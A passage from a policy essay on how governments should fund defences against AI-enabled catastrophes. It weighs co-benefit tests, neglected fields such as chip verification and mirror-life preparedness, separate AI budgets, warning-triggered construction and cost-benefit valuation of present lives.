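One argument against requiring present payoff is that familiar threats already have people working on them. Hospitals buy influenza vaccines and banks employ fraud teams, but hardly anybody works on checking how others use chips. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments have not yet set out any policy response to mirror life. A rule that funds only measures useful today will send new money to problems that many people already work on.

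A rough calculation shows how strong this can be. If the 50 people working on verification cost $300,000 each, the field spends $15 million a year. The United States spends about $34 billion on defence against cybercrime, at the $100 a person that Clayton reported. Another $15 million would double spending on verification but raise spending on cyber defence by only 0.04%. If each doubling of effort in a field brings a fixed gain, the money would do equal good in both only if doubling cyber defence were worth about 1,600 times as much as doubling verification.

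New money in a crowded field may also replace existing funding, as it did when states received preparedness grants and cut their own health budgets. A neglected field has almost no existing funding to replace, so nearly the whole grant pays for additional work.

Neglect does not show that a field is worth funding. Few people may work on verification because rival governments have shown little interest in using it, and if that never changes, doubling the effort would achieve nothing. The complaint that the test favours crowded fields is much fairer about cyber defence and mail filters than about pandemic preparation, where the test would send money to some badly neglected work. Standby vaccine factories, for example, passed the co-benefit test by a wide margin, but nobody has built them.

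### Do public reasons have to satisfy the sceptic?

The case for requiring present payoff starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that estimates of AI catastrophe have no firm basis. On this view, a government that spends taxes based on such estimates is asking people to pay for a guess, and it should offer reasons a sceptic could accept.

But the test replaces the guess with zero, which is itself a very confident estimate. Someone who doesn't know p has no particular reason to act as if it were 0% rather than 1%. As with Z, a buyer of the extra respirators only has to judge whether a severe AI-enabled pandemic is more likely than once in 1,900 years. That is still a hard question, but a sceptic who answers "no" has to defend that answer.

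Governments also spend on other threats without every sceptic's agreement. Officials had to decide whether to reinforce cockpit doors, for example, without a reliable forecast of hijackings. N depends on shaky estimates too, since much of the expected loss from pandemics comes from rare, severe ones. If a weak record disqualified AI threats, it would also disqualify much of the ordinary case for preparing for pandemics.

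The smallpox campaign is a better argument for the required use, because officials asked health workers to risk their health over a threat they had no way to assess. It is reasonable to ask for better evidence when a measure endangers or restricts particular people than when it adds a few cents to everybody's taxes.

Having no rule at all is also dangerous. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid regulating AI heavily for now, and should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on building up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate it later. They say that even if money has a 95% chance of being wasted, the other 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over.

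That claim implies a benefit 20,000 times as large as the cost. For the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successful outcome would have to be worth about $1.7 trillion. The centre's work might be worth that much if it prevented a disaster, but we can't infer from the size of the disaster how much one agency reduces its probability. The same reasoning could justify almost any proposal, including two that contradict each other. Winter and Bullock do limit the argument to measures that seem likely to help overall and barely slow innovation, which removes the worst proposals but doesn't rank the rest.

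A government can be disciplined about spending without requiring every measure to pay off against present threats. It could ask supporters of each AI-specific defence for the break-even probability, evidence that the equipment works, and a limit on the cost if the threat never appears. The Institute for Progress's payoff criterion already exempts cheap measures, and most verification research would qualify for that exemption, as would an agreement not to build mirror life. Respirators for the whole country would cost more than $1 billion a year and would need a stronger argument.

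### A separate budget

One alternative is to set aside a fixed sum for AI-specific defences, so that they don't compete with influenza vaccines for funding. A sceptic would then know the most that could be wasted. A budget of $100 million a year would cost each American about 30 cents.

Coefficient Giving, a private funder, already chooses biosecurity projects by how much they would help against engineered threats, and it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. Its priorities include respirator stockpiles, air filters that people can make from household materials, and rules for mirror biology. It says it is much less likely to fund two technologies on the Institute for Progress's list, ultraviolet lamps for occupied rooms and genetic sequencing for early warning. So a funder that starts from the worst threats still buys many things that help now, but not always the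 ones that would help most in an ordinary year.

Philanthropy can pay for prototypes and advocacy, but not for a national stockpile on the scale of the one above. A public budget for such a stockpile would need a way to handle defences that work against both AI and present threats. The simplest is to split the bill. In the earlier example, Y cost 100 a year and returned 60 against present threats. The health budget could pay 60 and the AI budget 40, and Y would still break even at a p of 4%. Each side would pay only for the benefits it believes in. Both would also have an incentive to argue about N, because a higher N moves costs from the AI budget to the health budget.

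Setting the size of the AI budget still requires a judgment about p, though a fixed sum hides that judgment. Agencies would also soon learn to describe ordinary projects as AI defences to get a share.

### Research now, construction after a warning

It may be cheaper to develop a defence now and build it only when the evidence gets worse. Small projects of this kind have begun for mirror bacteria. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect mirror organisms by the light their molecules give off. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which would show how a mirror bacterium might cope with ordinary ones without creating anything dangerous.

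Whether to wait for a warning depends on how often one would come in time. Z, the invented defence with no present benefit, costs 100 a year and returns 4,000 in a year when the threat arrives. Suppose research costs 5 a year and, after a warning, the government pays the full 100 a year. Suppose also that false alarms are common, so the government pays this in twice as many years as the threat arrives.

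| Policy | Net benefit per year at p = 1% | Net benefit per year at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −60 | 100 |
| Wait, with half of warnings in time | 13 | 85 |
| Wait, with one warning in ten in time | −3 | 5 |

If half the warnings come in time, waiting is better than building now when p is below about 4.3%. If only one in ten comes in time, waiting is never the best policy, because it loses money when p is below 2.5% and building now is better above that.

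Threats differ greatly in how much warning they give. Kalra and colleagues think mirror life would give few reliable early warnings, and that prevention may be impossible once the first organism exists. There are still milestones on the way, such as a working mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Cooper and Sweere describe this as a much greater challenge than anything achieved so far. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and bring it within reach of more people. A mirror ribosome would be a clear signal to start making medicines only if its makers published the work.

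For chips, the signal would be partly political, and governments would probably know they were negotiating. The Institute for Progress proposes "if-then" commitments, in which a measured level of capability or risk triggers an agreed response. Plans for switching off AI services can't wait for a signal, because an incident may be over in hours. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already recommended both written triggers and regular drills, and the drills matter more for these shutdown plans.

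A trigger also has to bind the people who control the money. Winter and Bullock warn that recruiting experts and designing legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Even a recent emergency may not prompt the spending, as the failure to restock respirators after 2009 showed. Congress would do better to approve the money in advance, for example through a trust fund like the one Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose for biological emergencies.

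### Counting only people who are alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Shulman and Thornley propose that governments include catastrophes in their ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that preventing the deaths of present citizens, valued as agencies already value them, is enough to justify spending far more than governments do. Some philosophers argue for preventing human extinction because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

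Reducing catastrophic risk has a large monetary value even without counting future generations. If preventing one death is worth $13 million, lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans by one in a million is worth $4.4 billion. A programme that costs $100 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of such a catastrophe by one in 44 million.

This method keeps the defences that the co-benefit test throws out, and it doesn't need a special fund or rule for AI. Some measures still fail it. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. A refuge would save few of the people alive today, so it is hard to justify unless citizens are willing to pay something for humanity's future. They think governments should count that willingness too.

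The method is weakest when the claimed reduction in risk is tiny. No experiment could show whether an agency reduces the probability of extinction by one in 44 million or not at all, so its supporters can always claim that it does. Standby vaccine capacity returns more than ten times its extra cost in a model whose assumptions people can check one by one. An AI-specific programme with a higher claimed return but no evidence of effect should not automatically displace it. The method also would not satisfy a sceptic who thinks AI catastrophe is impossible, but the sceptic's estimate of zero would become one of several, all open to the same questions.
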